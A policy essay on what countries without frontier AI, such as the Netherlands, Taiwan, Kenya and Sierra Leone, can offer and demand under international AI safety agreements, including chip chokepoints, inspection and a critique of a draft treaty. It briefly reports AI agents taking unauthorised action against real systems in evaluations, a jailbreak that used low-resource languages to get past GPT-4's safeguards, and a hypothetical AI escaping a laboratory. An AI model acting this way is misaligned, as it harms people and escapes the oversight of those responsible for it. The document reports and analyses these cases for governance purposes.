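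Three tests help to value a contribution: whether the agreement would fail or work much worse without it, how long others would need to replace it, and how much the country gives up to provide it. A country that gives up a lot has a stronger claim to something in return. It also matters how much a country would hurt itself by withholding its contribution, since nobody will believe a threat that would ruin the country making it.

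### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can stop production by withholding supply. The market shares in the table are approximate figures for 2025, and the times are rough estimates.

| Input | Main suppliers and share | When a stop would hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML (Netherlands), 100 per cent | After a year or more, or within months if repairs stopped too | About ten years |
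| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), 90 per cent | Within weeks | Five years or more |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), 80 per cent | Within weeks | Two to four years |
| Light-sensitive coatings for the finest patterns | Several Japanese firms, 90 per cent | Within months | Several years |
| Machines that apply the coatings | Tokyo Electron (Japan), 90 per cent | After a year or more | Several years |

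All five inputs pass the first test easily. On the second, a supplier has leverage from when its customers run short until they find a replacement. The Japanese coatings spoil within months, so customers would run short soon. Factories would keep using the ASML machines they have, so a halt in deliveries would at first only prevent expansion. But ASML's leverage would then last a long time, because ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn the technology into a commercial product.

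The Dutch chokepoint also affects American AI companies mostly through their suppliers. These companies do not manufacture chips themselves, so the Netherlands could hurt them only by cutting off TSMC and the Korean memory makers, with which it has no dispute. TSMC could hurt them directly, but it gets about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America.

Governments have rarely used a chip chokepoint against a friendly country, but Japan did in July 2019. During a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens, officially for security reasons. Korean chip factories kept running by drawing on stocks, buying coatings from a Japanese company's plant in Belgium and finding other sources of hydrogen fluoride. Japanese exporters lost business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

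China had more success against the United States in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets. Some car factories stopped production within weeks, and that autumn Washington suspended a new export rule in return for a pause in China's latest restrictions. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the Trump administration still considers China's easing of the restrictions insufficient a year later. A supply threat can therefore change the policy of even a frontier AI power, but China could absorb American retaliation far better than the Netherlands or South Korea could.

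### The American hold over the same suppliers

ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and American export law covers many foreign goods made with American technology. In 2020 the United States extended that law to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer. In doing so, the United States used Taiwan's chokepoint against China. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so these countries would find it much harder to use their chokepoints against the United States.

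Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, nevertheless thinks middle powers should be ready to threaten to slow or divert critical inputs such as ASML's lithography machines (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*). He wants them to build frontier models together and expects the United States to try to stop them with tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia's chips or limits on American coding agents. The threat could deter a moderate American measure. If it failed, the middle powers would lose chips and intelligence at once, while the United States would not feel the loss of new machines for a year or more.

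Chokepoints also become less effective as countries use them. China has made AI chips on older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. It has also built a prototype of a machine like ASML's, though as of late 2025 it had not produced a working chip. Every new restriction gives Chinese companies a larger guaranteed market for such substitutes. The United States is also reducing its own dependence, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. A Dutch or Taiwanese threat to cut off supplies will probably be less effective in 2035 than it is now.

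Suppliers that want to use their leverage would lose less business by attaching conditions to sales than by refusing them. TSMC could record the serial number and first buyer of every advanced chip, and Korean memory makers could do the same for their products. They would lose only some customers who wanted secrecy, and an inspectorate would gain information that is hard to get elsewhere. Chatham House also suggests that middle powers offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

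### When a chokepoint is worth most

The value of a chokepoint depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes four scenarios, which differ in how fast the frontier advances and in how far the best systems outperform cheaper ones, such as models that anyone can download. The study calls this gap in performance the "frontier premium".

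| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds advanced systems that others cannot easily copy, and more computing power brings large gains. The United States keeps its lead in chips, can restrict access to the best models, and has reason to do so. Another country's best hope may then be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such chokepoints useful in almost every future, but most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

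When the gap between the best models and those a country can download is small, access is less of a problem. The country then gains more from using AI in its offices and factories than from threatening a supplier, and fast progress makes adoption urgent. When the gap is large and progress is slow, a chokepoint still helps to secure access, and even a slow-acting one like ASML's has time to work. Fast progress is a problem for the Carnegie argument, because if the decisive advances come within a year, withholding new lithography machines would take effect too late and only the chokepoints in chips and memory would matter.

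At the end of 2026 progress is fast, and on Raschka's figures the best downloadable model trails the best public one by only three months. That is closer to Transform or Die than to Chokepoint World, although the companies' unreleased models may make the true gap larger. A larger gap could leave other countries more exposed if the US cut off access to the best models, as it did in June 2026. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its strongest model, Mythos, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The order, which was later lifted, applied to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as much as to countries that supply nothing, so their chokepoints had not deterred Washington.

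The Carnegie scenarios are mainly about who gets access. A chokepoint helps an agreement limit dangerous training as long as that training needs many advanced chips. If better algorithms made the same training possible on a tenth of the chips, Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation would do much less to detect and prevent it.

### What the suppliers signed in November 2026

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing Reuters, lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to coordinate how they protect the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI. Jiji Press says the pact is meant to keep key technologies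 from hostile actors who could gain a military or intelligence advantage, and interprets it as a message to China just before a summit between the US and China.

The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The declaration provides for five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), it does not specify how governments will carry out these commitments. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this the government had committed.

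The declaration defines its terms broadly. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, know-how and the means of making them, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports and energy systems, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The signatories have not adopted a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export limits on China. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

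So far, the declaration is mostly an endorsement. If the working groups produce common export controls, Japan and South Korea will have made a real contribution to keeping technology from China, but not to making frontier AI safer. None of the reported terms gives them a say in how fast or how carefully American companies build. The commitments do not legally stop Japan from threatening to withhold coatings from American suppliers, though such a threat would clearly go against their spirit.

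The Netherlands and Taiwan, which have the tightest chokepoints, were not among the ten signatories. According to news reports, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. European governments had hesitated over vague definitions, a dispute about the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). When the EU joined Pax Silica itself in June, the Commission stressed that the founding text was not legally binding. France was among the most vocal sceptics, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

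### Taiwan

An agreement that counts chips would be hard to make work without Taiwan, but Taiwan cannot join most treaties. Only about a dozen states recognise its government, and China, which claims the island, opposes its membership of any body made up of states. Even Pax Silica treats Taiwan separately. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan".

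Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem more than fifty years ago. Taiwan's government ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 as the Republic of China, but in 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) soon did the same. Inspections in Taiwan continued under an agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States, which supplied the island's reactors and fuel. The IAEA calls its dealings with Taiwan non-governmental, and Beijing has tolerated them.

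American pressure provided much of the restraint on Taiwan that membership normally would. In the 1970s, Washington pushed Taiwan to stop dangerous work in its secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States with evidence that the programme had continued. The United States then forced Taiwan to shut the research reactor that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Inspectors had been visiting Taiwan throughout, but their visits alone had not stopped the programme.

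Under a three-way agreement on chips, Taiwan could admit inspectors to count TSMC's output, and the United States could report where the chips went. China would be harder to satisfy than it was over reactors, because the count would also limit China, and it would want to know that the United States and Taiwan were not hiding chips. A technical body with Chinese staff could help, though Taiwan would worry about espionage. Taiwan would also have duties set by a body in which it had no vote, as it does with the IAEA.

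Taiwan's contribution passes the necessity test better than any other, and replacing it would take years. Yet Taiwan could hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States, the country most likely to help defend it. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips discourages a Chinese attack, so moving factories abroad could reduce their safety as well as their income. Taiwan would give up much less by opening the production records. TSMC would have to reveal some of its customers' secrets, but the factories would stay in Taiwan.

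### Sites, electricity and neutral ground

An agreement may need places where both the United States and China can monitor what computers are doing. They could run joint safety experiments in a data centre in a third country, or store there the chips they had agreed not to use. The host would provide land, electricity and guards, and could cut the power if either side broke the rules.

Kazakhstan does something similar for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has stored a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA owns and can sell to a country whose normal supply fails for political reasons. The United States and a private donor provided much of the roughly $150 million for the project, and the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway also contributed. Kazakhstan provides the site and covers part of the running costs. Kazakhstan was an acceptable host partly because it had given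 up the nuclear weapons left there after the Soviet collapse and had experience with uranium.

Some agreements need a host site, but many countries could provide one, so no single host can demand much in return. Norway, Canada and Brazil all have abundant hydroelectric power. A host with an unreliable grid or a government close to one side would be less useful. Hosting can also place a considerable burden on local people. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

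### Inspectors and testing institutes

Countries without frontier AI could supply many of the inspectors for an international agreement. The United States would not let Chinese officials inspect its laboratories on their own, and China would object just as strongly to American inspectors. The inspection body could replace the inspectors from any one of these other countries, but not from all of them at once. Paying the inspectors modest salaries would be easier than training them to understand a frontier company's work without having worked for one.

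Finland had no chemical weapons to give up, but it began building expertise in detecting them in 1973, two decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Finnish chemists developed methods for identifying traces of nerve agents and later trained hundreds of analysts from developing countries. A country with good universities but no frontier AI could similarly develop methods for verifying AI agreements and train analysts from other countries.

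Britain's AI Security Institute shows that governments outside the two main AI powers can already test frontier models. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But developers decide how much access outside testers get unless the law requires a certain level of access, so the institute's work is partly a contribution from the companies.

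Close alignment with one side can make a country's inspectors less useful. China might reject staff from Japan or Britain because their governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, much as countries can refuse particular IAEA inspectors. Swiss, Brazilian or Indonesian staff would probably be easier to accept. A country that wants to work with the United States to use a chokepoint may therefore have to leave tasks that require neutrality to others.

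### Market access and law

A government with a large market can require companies to meet its conditions before they sell there. This works if the profit from the market is larger than the cost of meeting the conditions. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in Brazil. It would pay $20 million for a safety test to keep that income. But if Brazil demanded a six-month pause that would cost the developer $10 billion worldwide, the developer would leave. Even governments with large markets can therefore secure tests and reports more easily than slower development. The EU, which can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, is in a stronger position than Brazil but faces the same limit.

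Most non-holders have so far made little use of this power. Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing the risks of general-purpose models, evaluating them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
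| Jurisdictions active in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22 per cent |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Governance bodies whose mandates are older than general-purpose AI | About four-fifths |

The other 78 per cent of provisions are in strategies, guidance and other texts that a developer can ignore without breaking the law. Prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait until someone has caused harm. Almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. If one without that power found that a model could help make a biological weapon, it could publish or pass on a warning but could not stop the sale.

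By the definition of a contribution, countries without frontier AI mostly offer the ability to observe. That has some value because an inspectorate will need trained evaluators and people who know how to handle incident reports. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

Stricter laws might not change the models themselves. European privacy law led firms to rebuild their data systems for all customers, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documents that EU law requires. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Leicht doubts that such rules can restrain American developers at all and advises governments to regulate how people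 use AI instead. Rules on use would protect a hospital from a bad diagnostic tool, but not from a criminal who uses a model abroad.

### Money and refusal to host

On the UN scale, countries other than the United States and China would pay 58 per cent of the inspectorate's budget, or $290 million of the $500 million in the earlier example. Either of those two could easily replace this money, but other governments would then trust the inspectors less. Contributing is also cheap compared with building their own frontier models. Reed, introducing the interview with Leicht, gives an estimate of about $500 billion over four years for allied democracies to do so, which is $125 billion a year, or 250 times the whole inspection budget.

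A country that refuses to host developers who evade the rules gives up the investment they would have brought. Its refusal matters most if developers could realistically move there. Kenya's electricity demand peaks at about 2.4 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need roughly two-fifths of that. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of electricity and money, which makes it a much likelier refuge and its refusal more valuable. As training needs fewer chips and less electricity, Kenya's refusal will become more important too.

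Small states have made this kind of contribution at sea. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a large part of the world's merchant fleet because shipowners like their low taxes and light rules. In 2004 all three agreed to let the United States board their ships if it suspected them of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. Under the Liberian agreement, the United States may board a ship if Liberia does not reply to its request within two hours. None of the three countries had a navy that could have searched the ships, but only they could give permission, because a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the state that registers it.

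### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders may only be able to learn from employees about a training run that a company or government is hiding. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Chang Hsien-yi exposed Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. The Paris Declaration promises that employees and others who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds will not face legal or professional retaliation.

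Neither the United States nor China signed it. A British whistleblowing channel could protect someone who works in a company's London office, but an engineer in San Francisco would still be subject to American law on trade secrets and official secrets. To be safe from prosecution, the engineer might need to move abroad and receive residence, a job and protection from extradition. Several countries could offer this, so no single one is essential, although a whistleblower in danger may have time to reach only one.

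A government that shelters someone who reports violations of an AI agreement may face serious consequences. In July 2013 several European countries closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane because they suspected that Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets, was on board. The plane had to land in Vienna, and Snowden was not on it. A small country would be safer if the agreement required every member to protect people who report violations, because the countries that build frontier AI would then have accepted the practice in advance.

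### A state with no chokepoint

Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration alongside Japan and the Netherlands. Unlike them, it plays no part in the chip supply chain, and its whole electricity system could not power even one of the largest AI data centres. No frontier AI company would change its plans to keep Sierra Leonean customers.

Sierra Leone has people who speak Krio, Mende and Temne, and model developers know little about how their safeguards perform in such languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. They got around GPT-4's safeguards for 79 per cent of the requests when they tried several of these languages, compared with under 1 per cent in English. Newer models may do better, but somebody has to check. Sierra Leonean testers would cost little to hire and would be hard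 to replace, and their work would also protect people in Sierra Leone.

The country can also report attacks on its own networks. A criminal group may try a new AI tool on a poorly defended ministry before using it elsewhere, and only that ministry has the records. Like data from the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations, these records are valuable because of where they are collected. Sharing them costs little money, though it may embarrass the government and reveal weaknesses to other attackers.

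Customs officers in these countries could look for smuggled chips. The United States is planning a pilot project in Panama that would combine shipping records, customs declarations and AI risk assessments to identify suspicious cargo. Up to $50 million is available for an award, but as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money. Panama has the advantage of its canal, but smugglers use many routes and will look for ports that nobody checks. A port such as Freetown, in Sierra Leone, would need equipment and training from abroad. Sierra Leone would have a fair case for asking other members of an agreement to pay, since the chips would be bound for other countries.

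For now, Sierra Leone's refusal to host a rogue developer would be little more than an endorsement of an international agreement, because such a developer could not find enough electricity there. The refusal could become a contribution if other countries also refused. If all 55 members of the African Union adopted the same rule, a developer expelled from Morocco or South Africa could not simply move to a neighbouring country, and Sierra Leone would be one of the states that could undermine the arrangement by leaving.

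## What these countries can ask for in return: access, protection and a vote

A country that opens its data centres to inspectors, reports attacks or searches its ports for smuggled chips can ask for access, protection and a vote in return. Access means the use of AI or a share of the income from it. Protection means commitments that reduce the harm AI does to the country. The vote would be on the rules the country has to follow.

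Access, protection and a vote cannot replace one another. If Kenya gets cheap use of the best American and Chinese models for all its hospitals, a gang abroad can still lock the hospitals' records. If the United States and China also help Kenya defend its networks, they can still agree next year to allow a far more dangerous training run, and Kenya may learn of it from the news. A vote would let Kenya oppose that decision, but it would not give Kenya's clinics a model to use. The three do support one another, because a ministry with a good model can defend itself better and a country with a vote can bargain for access.

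### Buying AI, securing the supply and sharing the proceeds

Benefit-sharing means giving countries that lack a technology access to its peaceful uses or a share of the income it produces. These arrangements differ mainly in who can end them.

Most countries now get access to frontier AI only by buying it. A clinic in Nairobi, for example, pays an American company for each use of a model. It gets the newest version without building anything, but loses access if the company raises the price or the American government intervenes. A supply guarantee would add a promise to keep selling. The nuclear fuel reserve in Kazakhstan backs a similar promise. The equivalent for AI would be a copy of a model's weights in a guarded data centre in a third country, ready to run if the usual supplier stopped. Companies would resist, because anyone who stole the copy would have the whole product.

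Shared computing gives a country time on chips instead of a model's answers, so its own engineers can adapt models to local languages or diseases. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes letting treaty members use the founding members' computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Poorer members would also get technical assistance, and richer ones would help cover their costs. A country could still lose this access, because whoever controls the data center can switch the chips off.

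Shared income is the hardest benefit to take back once paid. Suppose frontier companies earn $300 billion a year, an invented figure, and pay 1 per cent of it to the roughly 6.4 billion people outside the United States and China. That comes to about 47 cents each, or $27 million for Kenya. At 2025 prices, Kenya could buy about 850 of Nvidia's H100 chips with the money, but not the building or electricity they need. Under a similar rule in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, countries that extract oil or minerals from the seabed more than 200 nautical miles offshore must eventually pay up to 7 per cent of the value into a common pool. More than forty years after states agreed on that rule, none has had to pay. A country that receives a percentage of the AI industry's earnings also gains when AI grows faster, so it has less reason to vote to slow it down.

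Indonesia showed in 2007 how a country can trade a contribution for access. It stopped sending bird-flu samples to the World Health Organization's (WHO) laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed that countries would share samples and that manufacturers would reserve part of their pandemic vaccine for WHO to distribute. No influenza pandemic has tested the manufacturers' promises yet. A country that supplies records of AI attacks on its networks could reasonably ask for similar access to the defensive tools that companies build from those records.

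### The cut-off of June 2026

Washington temporarily cut off foreign customers from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, though the customers had done nothing to lose their access. Anthropic wanted to serve them, and many were in allied countries. A contract with the company was little help, because the company had to obey its own government. A promise of supply is therefore worth much more if the supplier's government makes it too.

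The harm from a cut-off depends on what a customer can use instead. Suppose a hospital network gains $2 million a year by using the best foreign model rather than a downloadable one. A sudden cut-off costs it $4 million if it has kept the downloadable model ready and $40 million if it has not. The foreign model is then worth using as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 50 per cent with the downloadable model ready, or 5 per cent without it. Because downloadable models are only about three months behind the best public ones, many customers can reasonably rely on foreign models if they keep a downloadable one ready. A ministry that needs the very best model to find weaknesses before attackers do cannot fall back on a downloadable one.

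A second supplier also helps. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times (2026). A government that can turn to both China and the United States has less to fear from either. But a treaty between the two could remove this advantage, because they might agree to cut off the same country.

A safety agreement also could not promise access without exceptions. If testers found that a model helped people make biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it quickly. It is hard, though, to stop a supplier from using safety as a pretext for cutting off access. One test is whether the supplier withdraws the model at home too. The June order applied only to foreigners, so it could not have been based on the view that nobody should use the model. A supplier may still have good reasons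 to distrust some foreign users, but it could explain those reasons to an independent panel and restore everyone else's access in the meantime.

### What a promise of protection could cover

The simplest promise would be that a holder will not use AI to attack a country that has no frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's draft treaty of November 2025, suggests a similar early step, in which the United States and China would declare that they will not be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Other countries would want clearer wording, because a promise not to attack first suits two rivals that might retaliate against each other but leaves open whether one of them could attack a Kenyan data centre that the other was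 using.

A broken promise of this kind would also be hard to prove. After a nuclear explosion there would be few suspects, but nobody has publicly identified the AI agents that broke into Swiss infrastructure operators in 2026. Suppose Kenyan investigators start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a certain government attacked their tax office. They then find tools that are five times as likely to appear in that government's attacks as in anyone else's. By the ordinary rules of probability, the suspicion rises to

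(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36 per cent.

Somebody else is still more likely to have done it. AI makes such clues less useful, because agents can rewrite an attacker's code until it no longer resembles earlier work. It also creates new evidence, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can see which account gave the instructions. Anthropic traced the theft of North African identity records this way. No such record exists for a model that the attacker has downloaded.

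A country with few investigators should therefore prefer promises it can check for itself. Kenya can tell whether an American company handed over an attacker's account records within three days, or whether help arrived, but not whether Washington ordered the attack. Kenya could also ask to receive warnings like the 2026 one about encryption at the same time as Washington's close allies. Washington could object that secrets leak when many people know them, which is a fair reason to withhold the method of attack but a weaker reason to withhold which systems to replace first.

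A government's promises about its behaviour, such as a promise not to attack other countries, do not protect those countries from accidents. An AI system could escape from a laboratory and spread through the world's computers even if the developer's government had kept its promises. Only limits on what the laboratory may build, checked by inspectors, reduce that danger, so a country that worries about it needs some influence over those limits.

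### Consultation, voting and veto

A state has consultation rights if others must hear it before they decide, even if they then ignore its views. It has a vote if its choice counts towards the result, and a veto if it can block the result alone. Consensus gives every member a veto, so adding Brazil to a two-member council that decides by consensus would give Brazil as much power to block decisions as the United States has.

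The value of one vote depends on how many states vote and what majority the rules require. Among 190 states that decide by simple majority, Kenya's vote will almost never decide the outcome, but the 55 members of the African Union voting together often could. A state also needs staff to use its vote well, as small delegations at the biological weapons talks discovered.

### The terms of one draft treaty

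The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, so its draft agreement is strict. Parties would stop all training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold researchers have used to identify frontier developers, and slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed in 2024. Parties would also place under monitoring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A two-member council of the United States and China would supervise a technical body that runs the system. The table compares the two council members with an ordinary party.

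| Subject | An ordinary party | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | May not do it | May not do it |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Need the same approval, so each must satisfy the other |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Must declare them and admit monitors | Must do the same |
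| New AI chips | Can normally buy them, under supervision | Can do the same |
| Chipmaking machines | Needs the council's unanimous consent | Need the same consent, but each has a vote on it |
| Budget | Pays no dues | Pay all of it |
| Information from inspections | Gets what the council considers appropriate in a dispute | Receive everything |
| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | May ask for one | Must both agree, so either can refuse |
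| Amendments | May suggest them | Adopt them |
| Withdrawal | Gives 12 months' notice and loses its clusters | Face the same terms on paper |

Kenya would lose little through the ban on the largest training runs, because nobody there is close to attempting one. The rules for the middle band matter more to it. For each word fragment in the training data, training takes roughly six operations per internal number in the model. A model of 7 billion numbers, trained on 300 billion fragments of Swahili and other text, would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about nine days to do this. Before starting, the Kenyan university would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical research, but either council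 member could veto the exemption. France and Canada would give up much more than Kenya, because they have companies that compete in this field.

In return, Kenya could continue to use existing models and buy supervised chips. Countries that stay out would normally get no chips, and the governance team suggests that members also ban imports of their AI services. Kenya would send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict, subject to the council's veto. If another party behaved suspiciously, Kenya could demand an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could also attend a conference every three years to review the treaty.

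The country's largest gain would be that American and Chinese companies also had to stop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers in place, whereas this draft puts the same limit on the laboratories most likely to cause a disaster. Someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 10 per cent could accept nearly everything else in the table in return for that limit, but anyone who thinks the danger is remote would object to a country having to ask two foreign powers for permission to train a small model.

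The offer of shared clusters, technical help and cost-sharing appears in the governance team's argument for the treaty but in none of the draft's fifteen articles. A government that joined because of it would have no clause to invoke if the support never arrived.

### Why only two countries would decide

One reason the institute gives for so small a council is that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and both will have outsized influence regardless of a treaty's terms. The draft would let the council add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, and leaves negotiators to decide which ones.

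Another reason is that the limits are easier to adjust quickly when there are fewer governments to persuade. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger does now, so a limit that nobody could lower quickly would soon be useless. The draft also bans research into better methods, but it predicts that some progress will still happen.

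Each argument supports less than the draft claims. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could already tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research immediately for 30 days without anyone's approval, which leaves time to consult other members, by video if necessary. The draft cites the board that oversees nuclear inspections as a precedent for its council, but that board has 35 members, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also bind only the states that ratify them, whereas amendments under the draft take effect for everyone once Washington and Beijing agree. According to the accompanying notes, major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the draft's text does not require it.

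A party that disliked an amendment could leave only if it put its clusters under the council's control or made them permanently unusable. The institute wants this rule to stop a country from joining, stocking up on chips and then racing for superintelligence. The rule would also hurt honest members. If Kenya had bought $2 billion of supervised chips, it would have to give them up to withdraw, so the more access it accepted, the weaker its threat to leave would become. After withdrawing, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions, which can include sabotage and air strikes against any state that is credibly building superintelligence. Other parties promise not to retaliate for these actions. The council reviews whether an attack was justified, but it acts only by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could block a finding against itself.

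Three repairs would keep the limits intact. A treaty article could state how much computing and money poorer members receive. The treaty could also require payment to a withdrawing member for its chips, as American law would require if the government seized chips from American owners. Finally, it could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for surprise inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop them. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. No member has ever used the procedure, so nobody knows whether a great power would respect it, but it prevents a suspect from vetoing its own inspection.

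The most valuable change would be to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The United States and China could tighten a limit together at once, because delay is dangerous. To loosen it, they would also need the consent of most other members, who would bear part of the added risk. Tightening can burden those members too. For example, lowering the cluster threshold to eight chips, an option in the draft, would bring many more universities under inspection. A tighter limit should therefore lapse after some months unless a wider vote confirms it.

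### Who decides when the limits end

The institute would keep its treaty in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which may take decades. It suggests signs that this point has come: researchers have solved safety problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work even for superintelligence, controls on misuse are strong, and a single project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed carefully. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty itself contains none of these conditions. The council could raise the training limit whenever both members agreed, and either member could keep the limit in place forever.

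Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer can end. None names a condition that would end the whole treaty once met. Most have a fixed term or let a member leave when its supreme interests are in danger.

A good condition for lifting the limits has to reflect the real danger and be easy to check, and these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Expert agreement that the problem is solved would reflect the danger better, but governments could argue for years over who counts as an expert. Counting accidents would be a poor guide, because someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause one, and a decade without accidents with today's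 models would prove little about more capable ones. If the condition were a joint international project, any country whose participation it required could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

Finke therefore proposes a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to draft the conditions while the limits already apply. If the parties could not accept those conditions by the end of the five years, they could agree to extend it by two years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is short because a developer has built a very large data centre in about four months, and members might need to respond to a non-member's project. The institute's draft sets a notice period of one year.

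The important difference for a non-holder is that if the parties disagree, the limits stay under the draft but appear to lapse under Finke's plan unless the parties agree to continue. That would let a holder that wanted to resume do so by refusing every proposal. A country that fears catastrophe should prefer the draft's rule, while one that fears exclusion has reason to prefer Finke's, since it would otherwise wait indefinitely for better medicine and growth. Finke also considers letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimity proves impossible. Countries without frontier AI would need to secure places in that group before signing, because they would have little to offer in exchange afterwards.

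### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The real talks are much more modest than either plan. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that, as "two leading AI powers", they should work together for the welfare of the whole international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were coordinating the talks, which would probably focus on issues such as export controls.

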